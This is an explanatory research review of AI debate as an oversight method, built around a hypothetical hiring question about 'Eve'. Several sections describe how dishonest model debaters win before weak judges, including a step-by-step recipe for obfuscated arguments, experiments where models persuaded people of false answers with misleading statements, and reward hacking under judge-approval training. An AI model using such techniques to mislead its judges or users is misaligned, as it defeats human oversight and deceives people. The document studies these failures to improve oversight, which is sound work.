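The detective debates, which varied the speeches but not the question, show that a judge can make the same mistake consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Liu's six model judges, accused the right person in all 17 versions of "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and the innocent suspect in all 17 versions of "The Missing Briefcase". Its verdicts were equally consistent in both cases, so consistency alone didn't show which was correct. The versions share many speeches, so they aren't 17 independent debates.

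Asking the judge a related question is a harder test than rewording the original one. After the debate on American policy towards supersonic flight, for example, Carro's group asked some judges about an accident in 2000. To answer either question correctly, judges needed to know that supersonic passenger aircraft had been in service. If the debate taught them this, they should do better on the second question too. Across the topics tested this way, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

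Eve's employer could run a debate about who wrote her main project and then ask the judge whether she could explain the project's design. If the debate doesn't change the judge's opinion on the second question, the judge may have responded to the debate's wording and learned little about Eve. A change would show that the debate affected what the judge believes about her, but not that the belief is true, since a false belief could affect the second answer just as easily.

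## Wrong answers that are easier to argue for

Even if a judge has no prior opinion about Eve, ignores speaking order and isn't swayed by lists or jargon, "Yes" could win 90 debates out of 100 and be wrong, because the wrong answer may be easier to argue for. This cause of a lopsided record is the hardest to detect, since it works through the arguments themselves. Subtracting the naive rate or reversing the order of the speeches doesn't remove it.

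### Short errors and long corrections

Even if a lie is harder to tell than to refute, the refutation has to fit into the debate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), language models discussed reasoning questions with people. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. GPT-5 repeatedly wrote that Mount Everest would stand about 0.15 mm high on it, when the right figure is about 0.04 mm. A debater could state the wrong figure in a few words, but an opponent would need the height of the mountain, the diameter of the Earth and a division to correct it, and the judge would have to follow all of it.

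Other errors are easy to correct. In another question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and people had to say when it was half as big as on day 10. The right answer is day 9, which takes one sentence to explain. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, no model gave up in any conversation.

Suppose a false claim about Eve takes 10 words and a refutation takes 40. If each debater gets three 100-word turns, the dishonest debater can make 30 such claims, while the honest one can refute only seven and has 20 words left for its own case. The honest debater's best plan may be to refute two or three claims thoroughly and hope that the judge stops trusting the rest.

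That distrust would often be justified. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, models made false statements 94% of the time when they argued for wrong answers and 7% when they argued for right ones. Part of this gap is expected, because defending a wrong answer usually means asserting something false. But a judge that treats every unanswered claim as conceded would still credit the wrong side with 23 claims.

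### Word limits and complicated truths

Suppose Eve left her last job after four months. The debater for "no" can say this in one short sentence, and it sounds bad. The debater for "yes" needs a paragraph to explain that her employer lost its main customer, closed her department and offered her a post in another city, and needs documents to prove it. With 100 words a turn, that debater may have to choose between explaining this and describing Eve's work.

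Experts face a severe form of this problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), which reports tests of debate with human debaters, points out that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time. Experts use concepts that shorten their arguments and that they may trust because of long experience, but in a debate they have to justify those concepts or do without them.

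An experimenter can look for this effect by changing only the word limit. If "yes" wins 40% of debates with 100 words a turn and 65% with 500, the shorter limit hurt the case for Eve. The difference wouldn't show which win rate is closer to the truth, because extra words also give the wrong side more room to mislead. Experiments that vary only the word limit on questions with known answers are hard to find.

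### Plenty of weak evidence

A judge may also give evidence the wrong weight. Suppose the debater for "yes" cites ten facts in Eve's favour, and each seems to be worth 0.3 in log-odds. All ten come from her own covering letter, so together they are worth only about 0.5. The debater for "no" has one strong point, which is that her main program loses data whenever two people use it at once. An engineer would give this point 4, but a judge who can't read the code gives it 1.

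The judge ends at 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, or 88% confident in "yes", and will pick "yes" in almost every debate. The engineer ends at 0.5 − 4.0 = −3.5, which gives "yes" a 3% chance of being right.

If the decisive evidence is missing altogether, for instance because only Eve's former manager knows that she is unreliable, the error does not come from the record, and "Yes" may still be the better-supported answer.

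The sheer number of arguments may also sway model judges. In a case study in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o played both persuader and listener. Giving the listener many superficially plausible arguments was more effective than appealing to authority at getting it to abandon a piece of general knowledge for a false claim. Appeals to authority worked better on a claim about a real person, so the best tactic seems to depend on the question.

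### Errors that neither debater can find

Longer speeches and a more expert judge would help with the problems above, but they would help much less with obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer in which neither debater can find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates about physics. Their judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Debaters on the wrong side kept finding ways to win, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides list their claims and then debate one of them in the next round. When debaters used ambiguous wording and later explained it in whatever way suited them, the researchers introduced cross-examination. None of the changes stopped dishonest debaters from winning with a long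 argument that contained a fatal error the honest debater couldn't pinpoint.

An honest debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, some tests can prove that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number has no factors, and argues in two steps that it has none below some value X and none above X. At least one step must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to know where a factor lies, and for some numbers nobody can work that out. The dishonest debater can then divide each range again.

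Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so failing to find the error means little. The physics arguments had no such obvious sign that an error would be hard to find, and as far as the researchers could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

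Their recipe is to keep choosing claims that are probably true if the wrong answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if it isn't. It works exactly in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be some statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater claims two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim, that A implies F, is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The debater can defend each claim with two more in the same way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false, and an honest debater has a 1 in 128 chance of naming it.

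The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. Suppose an argument has 60 steps that must all hold, and the judge is 99% sure of each one. If the possible errors are independent, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion. A dishonest opponent can then say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest opponent would say about an obfuscated argument.

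A wrong answer can win most of its debates if the flaw in its argument is hard to find. If the argument has 100 steps, one of them bad, and neither debater knows where the flaw is, a debate with room to check five steps will find it 5% of the time. The wrong answer wins the other 95% of debates. A sound argument might do little better. If the judge mistakenly rejects 1% of good steps, the sound argument loses 4.9% of its debates and the flawed one loses 9.7%. Someone who sees a 90 to 10 record can't tell which kind of argument produced it.

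If 20 of the 100 steps were bad, five random checks would find at least one 68% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checks are enough only when an argument is small or when it would take many errors to overturn it.

Repeated debates could help if the debaters kept using the same argument. With five random checks per debate, 100 debates would have a 99.4% chance of finding the single bad step at least once. In the win count, this discovery would appear only among the few losses, so Eve's employer should read the debates that the usual winner lost. But a model may build a new argument each time, with the flaw in a different place.

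Debaters can't spell out 100 steps in three short speeches. In the usual self-play formats, the unchecked steps would more likely be part of a calculation or technical claim that one debater asserts and the other can't find a flaw in.

### Making the prover find the error

In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the honest side had to point to the flaw. The main theoretical reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), moves that burden to the debater who made the argument. One debater, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part and bets that the estimator's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part. In the last round, a human judges whether the estimate was off.

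Suppose an argument has one bad step in 100, and the prover divides it into four groups of 25. The estimator can identify the conclusion as wrong but can't locate the error, so it assigns each group a 75% chance of being sound, and no chance that all four are. The prover could bet that 75% is too low for a given group. If it can't locate the error either, it gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, for an average of zero. Dividing a group further doesn't help, since the estimator can lower the probability of error it assigns to each part in proportion.

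The prover also gets a starting reward that depends on the probability the estimator assigned to its answer. Here that probability was zero, so the prover earns nothing, and to win it would have to find its own mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d levels. On nearly all questions that meet their conditions, an honest prover can secure

expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

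whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff across questions to

average payoff ≤ (share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Ignoring η, a prover that is right 60% of the time can earn at most 60% of what an honest prover is sure to get. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided that each claim has few parts.

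The first result has two conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion in its argument, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are related. (The July 2026 revision defines stability in this way to correct an error in the original main theorem.)

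Suppose two thirds of all studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a chain where every step must hold, a single error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ equals the number of steps and the guarantee is no better than checking steps at random.

The method doesn't solve the original physics examples because the honest arguments there were also long chains, and the method can't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose to err on the side of safety, so an honest prover with only an unstable argument loses. The judge avoids accepting a false conclusion but may miss a true one that both debaters know.

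The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing it from the right answers to the subquestions, which nobody has in a real debate, so training has to find the estimator another way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with language models and reinforcement learning. Their debaters ended up exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or playing in ways that conveyed no useful information. Better training might change that, but so far the guarantee is theoretical.

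The idea of stability is useful even in ordinary self-play. If the case for Eve rests on ten work samples and eight are good, one mistake about a sample hardly matters. But one mistake in a chain of ten inferences could reverse the answer, so a high win rate is weaker evidence when the case depends on such a chain.

### Persuading people of true and false claims

Experiments on persuasion offer some evidence about how often wrong answers are easy to argue for, although most have a single persuader and no opponent.

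In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people first answered questions alone, then discussed some of them with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which argued for an assigned answer. Across the 677 conversations in which the model argued for a different answer from theirs, people switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when that answer was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

The correct side therefore had an advantage of 10 percentage points, or 0.55 in log-odds. If two such persuaders argued against each other before an undecided judge, and their effects added up, the correct side would win about 63% of debates. That is much less than the 88% that Khan's group found with human judges, who could rely on verified quotations from a hidden story.

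The advantage grew with the listener's confidence, from about 1 point for people who had rated their confidence at 50 to 17 points for those at 90. Nearly all of this difference came from people who had started with the right answer. The model talked them out of it 82% of the time at a confidence of 50 and 60% of the time at 90. People who had started with the wrong answer switched 83% and 77% of the time at the same confidence levels.

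Truth's advantage came mainly from what confident listeners already knew. This is discouraging for debates before a judge with no opinion, because truth had the smallest advantage with undecided listeners. But when a lone persuader succeeds more than 80% of the time, true claims have little room to do better than false ones, and an opponent might expose weaknesses that undecided listeners miss on their own.

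Another comparison suggests that the discussion matters. When people saw only a hint naming an answer, they accepted 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones, so the true answers evidently weren't more plausible by themselves. In conversations, without feedback on who was right, they accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones. But each model was either always truthful or always wrong during these conversations, so some of this gap may reflect the impression it had made earlier.

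Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found less of an advantage. They gave 888 people a quiz with ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, that argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn money for succeeding. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

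| Persuader | Correct alone | Correct when persuader was right | Correct when persuader was wrong | Shift towards right answer | Shift towards wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 0.51 | 0.80 |

The last two columns are in log-odds. Quiz takers gave Claude's answer 82% of the time when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, but people working alone already got 70% right. From that starting point, Claude moved quiz takers almost equally far towards right and wrong answers, while DeepSeek moved them further towards wrong ones. The difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance or to its questions.

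People became more wary as the quiz went on. With each further question, their agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points, while their agreement with its right answers showed no clear decline. A model judge that reads each self-play debate without memory of earlier ones can't learn from experience like this.

### Whether stronger debaters help

Arnesen and colleagues expect debates between better models to give more accurate verdicts as long as skill at refuting grows with skill at arguing. In self-play, a stronger model improves both sides. It may notice the fault in Eve's program, or find a ten-word reply where a weaker model needed 40. In Khan's experiments, the correct answer's advantage grew with the debaters' skill, which supports this expectation.

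The persuasion experiments are less encouraging. In the quiz, Claude outperformed human persuaders by 0.28 in log-odds when arguing for right answers and by 0.30 when arguing for wrong ones, so its greater skill helped both about equally. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. True answers had a smaller advantage with GPT-5 (15 percentage points) than with humans (32 points), perhaps because people struggle to defend false answers, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

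Newer models may also be less likely to abandon a wrong answer. On the questions used with both models, GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in 4.6% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, and GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of such conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Excluding the conversations in which a model abandoned its position reduced the overall advantage of truth from 0.55 to 0.43, and the advantage was no longer quite statistically significant.

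Whether a wrong answer wins because it is easier to argue for depends heavily on the judge's ability to follow the arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a single model trained on a judge's approval in mathematics, approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Training with an opponent could reduce this problem. The research group Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was above that level when judging debates by Opus 4.6.

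Obfuscated arguments could remain a problem no matter how much the debaters improve. A stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one would miss, but it can also write longer arguments, and its self-play opponent is no better than it is at searching them for flaws.

Eve's employer could rerun the debates with a stronger model on both sides and the same judge. If the win rate for "yes" falls from 90% to 60%, the weaker model probably missed good replies for "no", unless the stronger model is just better at misleading the judge. If it stays at 90%, the case for Eve may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the stronger model still can't find or the judge can't recognize.

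## Moral and opinion questions

Eve's work will eventually show whether she deserved an interview, but some other questions about her can't be settled that way. Suppose she once promised an employer to keep quiet about a dangerous fault, then broke her promise and warned customers. Even if "she was right" wins 90 out of 100 self-play debates, nobody can look up the correct answer, or check how often answers to such questions with similar win rates have been correct in the past.

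Most debate experiments avoid questions like this because there is no way to score the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. The same group later ran the 2026 experiments on judges' beliefs.

### The same answer from different debaters

Carro and colleagues collected 300 questions. Most were moral choices, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times. The researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model was inconsistent, which left 145.

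The four models debated one another in all six pairings, each taking three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In simultaneous debates, each model in a pair defended both stances, and the judge saw the speeches in both orders. In sequential debates, the two models took turns speaking. There were also consultancy sessions.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the more popular stance | Share expected from coin tosses |
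|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The last column is above 50% because whichever stance is ahead counts as the more popular one. Even so, the judge's verdicts were far more consistent than chance would produce.

Which model was arguing mattered surprisingly little. In simultaneous debates, o3 had an Elo rating of 111 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88, a large difference in skill. But of the 870 comparisons between two models (six pairings on 145 questions), only 185 remained after Carro's group excluded ties. In most of the ties, the same stance presumably won whichever model defended it.

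Carro and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but the 84.5% figure isn't enough to establish it. A judge that voted on its prior opinion could produce this figure, but so could a judge with no opinion if the arguments for the popular stance were always better by 1.7 units of log-odds. Changing the debaters doesn't distinguish these cases, because four capable models would all find the obvious arguments. A naive judge would have helped distinguish them, but the experiment didn't include one.

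The consultancy sessions are a little more informative. Four of the eight sessions on each question argued for each stance, so a judge who always sided with the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. The judge gave one stance 77.7% of its verdicts, so it must have rejected at least 55% of the consultants who argued for the other. Either it already favored the first stance, or it could tell that those consultants' arguments were weak without hearing a rebuttal.

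On many of these questions, both were probably true. One is whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and another is whether to joke about the height of a stranger who can't reach a high shelf. Dropping the questions on which models wavered probably left a larger share of these easy cases. The verdicts might be less consistent on a real dilemma like Eve's.

The debaters may also have tailored their speeches to the wrong judge. Their instructions described a judge whose character clashed with the model's beliefs, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice, but the actual judge was instructed to be objective. Speeches written for the described judge may have persuaded the actual one less, in which case its verdict would depend more on its prior opinion.

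### Arguing for and against the model's own belief

All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended the stance they believed. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both argued for what they believed, but it fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against what it believed.

Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They point out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer isn't lying, and might argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth. On this view, the disadvantage comes from defending something the debater doesn't believe.

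The judge's own views could also explain why the models won more often when defending their beliefs. The four models seem to have agreed on most questions, since the group could sort nearly all of them by the moral norm that the models put first. If the judge usually agreed too, each model would win more often with the shared belief even if it argued both sides equally well. If a judge's preference leads it to pick one stance 84.5% of the time, that stance's defender has an advantage of nearly 300 Elo points. The best evidence would come from questions on which the debaters held different beliefs.

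Carro's group had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The group suggest that arguing against one's belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they aren't sure the comparison holds for language models. An unpopular stance may also simply need more explaining.

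The side that lost more often had the higher-rated arguments, so the win rates can't simply have measured how well each side argued, at least by GPT-5-chat's standards. A reader can find the case for taking a bribe clear and well supported and still reject it.

Sequential debates also seemed to favour the second speaker, who won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings. However, the first speaker chose its stance, and the second had to take the other one. Models often chose the stance that would please the judge described in their instructions instead of the one they believed. The second speaker then had to defend what the models did believe, in front of a real judge that may have believed it too. Swapping the speaking order didn't solve this, because whichever model went first still chose its stance. Some of the second speaker's success may therefore have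 come from its stance and not from having the last word.

### Why self-play doesn't cancel the model's own opinion

Carro's debates were all between different models, so they aren't direct evidence about self-play. But if a model argues better for what it believes, the copy defending that belief has an advantage even in self-play.

Suppose a model is asked whether Eve was right to break her promise, and its belief that she was makes it 100 Elo points more persuasive when arguing "yes". If the arguments on both sides are equally good and the judge is neutral, "yes" will win 64% of the debates. If the judge would instead pick "yes" 65% of the time without a debate, adding the two effects in log-odds gives "yes" a win rate of 77%, even though the arguments favour neither side.

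The judge and debater models will often lean the same way, because they learn from similar text and their developers train them towards similar values. A record of 77 to 23 might then mean only that both models approve of what Eve did. A model with the opposite opinion could produce the opposite record by debating itself on the same question.

The size of this effect in self-play is unknown, and it might be negative. If GPT-5-chat's ratings are a guide, the copy arguing against its belief could have the advantage with a judge that scored mainly on clarity and evidence.

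### Debaters that drift from their side

A model can also fail to defend its assigned side. Khan's debaters sometimes admitted that their answer was wrong, and a model could do the same on a moral question because it finds the stance objectionable. Carro and colleagues told their debaters not to concede or abandon their stance. In their 2026 experiments, they also required each debater to keep to one general line of argument, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and drift towards arguing much the same position in different words.

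Instructions like these may not be enough. *Stance Drift* (2026) examined whether language models preserve an assigned position when they write about policy proposals. All the models tested sometimes failed, and changing the prompt or output format only partly helped. Some of the failures were language errors rather than signs of conviction. Models made mistakes when they had to argue against a proposal that already contained a "not". They could also mistake a supporting argument for an opposing one when it was cautiously worded and acknowledged the other side.

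Either kind of failure can produce a lopsided record. Suppose the copy arguing that Eve was wrong drifts into defending her in 30% of debates and loses all of those, while the two sides split the rest evenly. The side defending Eve then wins 65% of debates, even though the sides are evenly matched when each has a defender. Dropping the debates with concessions would bring the record back to 50%, but it could also discard evidence, because a model might concede when its stance really is indefensible.

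Reading the other side's arguments probably doesn't change the model's opinion much. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), several models discussed a question as a committee, with no assigned sides. They expressed more or less agreement depending on the tone they were told to use, but kept their initial choice in more than nine out of ten comparisons. If opinions are this stable even when models can take any position, a model assigned a side in a debate is likely to keep its initial leaning through its last speech.

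### Debaters' confidence

A debater's own estimate of how well it is doing may not reveal that its side is hopeless. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy motions over three rounds and privately estimate their chance of winning after each speech. When models debated identical copies of themselves and knew that their opponents were equally capable, their average estimate rose from 64.1% after the opening speech to 75.2% after the last. Only one copy can win, so the average should have been 50%. In 35% of these debates, both copies ended up more than 75% confident of winning.

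When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models started with an average estimate of 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. Asking them to consider how their opponent might win worked better, limiting the rise to about three points in a separate test. Human college debaters are also overconfident, at about 65% on average, but their estimates vary much more.

A debater's confidence is a poor way to check a lopsided win rate. The copy arguing that Eve was wrong may predict that it will win even while losing 90 of 100 debates. The difference between the two copies' estimates could be more useful than either estimate alone, since the overconfidence they share would cancel. But the difference might only reflect which side the model favors.

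### Lopsided motions in competitive debating

Competitive debaters also argue for assigned sides, but if one side keeps winning, they usually conclude that the organisers chose a bad motion (the statement under debate). The Oxford Union tells entrants to its schools' competition that a motion has no "correct" answer. Register (2016), in *Public Debate Guide*, advises organisers to avoid topics that lean towards one side.

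Tournament software can test whether a motion favored one side. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* describe a chi-squared test that assumes both sides win equally often, then grades the motion by how strongly the results contradict that assumption. A poor grade means the motion was unbalanced at that tournament, with those teams, but it doesn't show why.

The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) publish how many debates each side won on each motion. In WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025), the most lopsided of the eight preliminary-round motions was about whether the Holy See should recognise China's underground Catholic church instead of the government-approved one. The opposition won 20 debates to 9, and the page marks the motion as imbalanced at the 5% level. But if all eight motions were perfectly balanced, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one result like that.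 Over all eight, the proposition won 120 debates and the opposition 110, and chance could easily produce the differences between motions (p = 0.12).

Prasad and Nguyen report that the opposition won about 70% of debates between language models on motions adapted from the same championships, even though they had tried to make the motions balanced. Human opposition teams won 48% in 2025. The two sets of motions differed, and the model judges often disagreed with one another and with themselves. Even so, the comparison suggests that the models, as debaters or as judges, introduced a bias towards the opposition that is absent from human debates.

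Human debates can also be clearly lopsided. Penn APDA's *Motion Statistics* (2025), from an American university tournament, include a motion that fast economic growth in poorer countries is better for animal welfare than slow growth. The opposition won 25 debates to 7. If each side were equally likely to win, a split at least that wide in either direction would happen about twice in a thousand times. An organiser would call this an unbalanced motion. But growth can bring more factory farming, so the opposition may have won because it was right, and the win count is consistent with both explanations.

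Debaters can sometimes tell in advance which side of a motion will be harder to win. Edudrift's *Motion Statistics* come from a tournament where teams could veto motions. When the motion was that single-sex schools are in girls' interests, 16 opposing teams vetoed it and no supporting team did. Supporters won 7 of the 9 debates that went ahead. On a motion against court-ordered behaviour programmes for men, supporters made 15 of the 17 vetoes and lost 6 of the 7 debates. But on two motions where the vetoes were less one-sided, the side that vetoed more often also won more often. The numbers are small, and the teams that most disliked a motion never debated it.

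An experimenter could also ask a model to choose which side to defend. If it chooses "yes" as the easier side, that is a second measure of the same imbalance, and it doesn't require a judge. The experimenter would have to leave out any description of the judge, because Carro's models readily changed sides to suit the judge.

A side's advantage can come almost entirely from one of its teams. At the 2023 world championships for universities, each side had two teams, and each team got between 0 and 3 points. On a motion about leaving a player out of a World Cup squad, opposition teams averaged 1.74 points and government teams 1.26 (WUDC, *Motion Statistics*, 2023). The opposition's opening team averaged 2.22, but its closing team averaged 1.27, about the same as the two government teams.

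No single debater's or judge's opinion can decide a motion's tournament record, because dozens of teams argue each motion before many judges. A hundred self-play debates with one judge model involve only two models, so the result can depend entirely on which side those models tend to favor.

### Three readings of a lopsided verdict

Suppose that after all this, "yes, Eve was right" still wins 90 debates out of 100. That record could mean at least three things, depending partly on what one thinks a moral question is.

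On a moral question, a higher self-play win rate for one answer could be evidence that the answer is right. A moral realist, who thinks that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion, could read it this way. So could someone who thinks the right answer is whatever an ideal judge would choose after hearing every argument. Both need some reason to believe that good moral arguments persuade the actual judge more often than bad ones.

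The experiments on factual questions only weakly support that, since debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the text. Everyone involved in Eve's dilemma can know all the facts, which makes it more like Kenton's closed tasks. An experimenter could test the judge on moral questions nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether to take the bribe. But the judge would probably get those right without a debate, so its success wouldn't show that debates help with harder cases.

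The record could instead be **a report of the judge's values**. This reading suits someone who thinks moral judgements express values and aren't true or false independently of them. It also suits an employer who has no theory of ethics but wants to know which decision fits her own values.

Hafer and Landa (2015), in *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate*, have a formal model of this kind of persuasion. In their example, an argument that human life outweighs everything else in a conflict of rights convinces only listeners who share that assumption. The others may take it as a reason to support the opposite side. Listeners don't fully know their own position, and they learn about it by noticing which arguments they find convincing. If a listener starts with no idea where she stands on a scale from 0 to 1, and has found r arguments convincing for one side and l for the other, her best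 estimate of her position is

(r + 1) / (r + l + 2)

Suppose the debate about Eve raises five considerations. A listener who is moved towards "yes" by four of them and towards "no" by one arrives at 5/7, or 71% of the way towards "yes". Another listener, who cares more about promises, is moved towards "yes" by only one and arrives at 2/7, or 29%. Neither made a mistake, though they heard the same debate. Hafer and Landa also prove that when there are only two options, debaters playing optimally will bring out every argument that could change the result. The proof assumes debaters can say as much as they like, which a 100-word limit prevents.

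This reading is useful only if the judge's values matter to the decision. If Eve's employer judges the debates herself, she learns something about what she thinks on reflection, but if Claude 3.5 Haiku judges them, she learns what that model favours. A model could stand in for a person or a community only if it reproduces their judgements, which Rahman's persona judges didn't clearly do. Debaters that have information about the judge's values and can choose their sides may also flatter the judge by arguing for what it already believes.

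Finally, the win record could reflect **the arguments available to each side**. On this reading, "yes" wins because there is more to say for it, or because its arguments are easier to fit into a short speech. A debate organiser would read the record roughly this way, and someone who doubts that there are moral truths could also accept this reading.

The win rate reflects how many good arguments each side has only if the debaters search both sides equally well and the judge gives each argument similar weight. A model inclined to answer "yes" may not search equally well, and its training text may contain many more defences of people who expose dangers than of people who keep secrets. The judge may also think that ten minor points in Eve's favour matter less than her having given her word, and will then vote "no" however many arguments support "yes". To find out only how many good arguments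 exist, one could have the model list them for both sides, without a judge.

What a disagreement between judges means depends on how their verdicts are interpreted. Suppose a second judge, who puts promises first, reads the same 100 transcripts and picks "no" in 80 of them. If the verdicts are evidence of the right answer, at least one judge is unreliable on this question. If they reflect the judges' values, both records can be accurate. If they are a count of arguments, at least one record is wrong, because both judges read the same arguments.

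## Separating support from the other causes

Eve's employer has a lopsided record that might have several causes besides real support. If she could measure each of these separately in log-odds, she could subtract them and see how much of the record could be due to real support.

### The win rate as a sum

Let A be the answer "interview Eve" and B the answer "don't interview Eve". In a self-play debate, the log-odds that the judge picks A are roughly

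J ± O + M + E + S

Positive terms favour A and negative terms favour B.

- J is the judge's prior opinion.
- O is the advantage of speaking first. It counts for A when A speaks first and against A when A speaks second.
- M is the model's leaning, meaning how much better this model argues for A than other models would, or than the material deserves, because it believes A.
- E is ease of arguing. It is how much further the arguments for A move the judge than the evidence warrants, whoever presents them.
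- S is real support, or how far the available evidence would move a judge who weighed all of it correctly.

Statisticians use sums like this for sports results. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every team has a strength, and the log-odds that one team beats another are the difference between their strengths. Davidson and Beaver added a term for home advantage in 1977. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes their version as

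log-odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + (α/2)x

where θᵢ and θⱼ are the strengths, and x is 1 if i has the advantage and −1 if j has it. So O is α/2. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the model to other measured influences. Liu and colleagues fitted a similar sum to their detective debates, with a term for the side that used rhetoric. In self-play the strengths cancel, and only the terms tied to the answers and the seats remain.

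The sum measures only A's lead over B. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make identical choices between pairs of items when one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. This limitation doesn't matter when the question is whether to interview Eve, because one of the two answers must be right. But two solutions to a mathematics problem can both be wrong, so A may have a large lead and still be wrong.

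### What each comparison removes

| Comparison | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both speaking orders | O, if going first helps both answers equally | J + M + E + S |
| Naive judge | J, if the judge keeps its whole prior opinion during the debate | M + E + S, and O unless the order is balanced |
| Other debater models | The part of M that differs between models | Any leaning the models share, and all the other terms |
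| Other judges | The parts of J and O that differs between judges | Any prior the judges share, and all the other terms |

**Speaking order.** Kenton and colleagues found that judge models often favoured one position over the other, more so in debates than in other formats. Running both orders didn't change average accuracy, so they suggest that randomising the order is enough. That works for an average over many questions. On a single question, randomising might put A first in 60 of 100 debates, so it is safer to have each answer go first in exactly 50.

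The correction assumes that going first affects both answers equally. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a version in which each team has its own home advantage, and warns that a single shared advantage may fit only because there are too few results to show otherwise. A single debate question has this problem because it gives two win rates, one for each order, but has three unknowns: A's lead, A's gain from going first and B's gain from going first.

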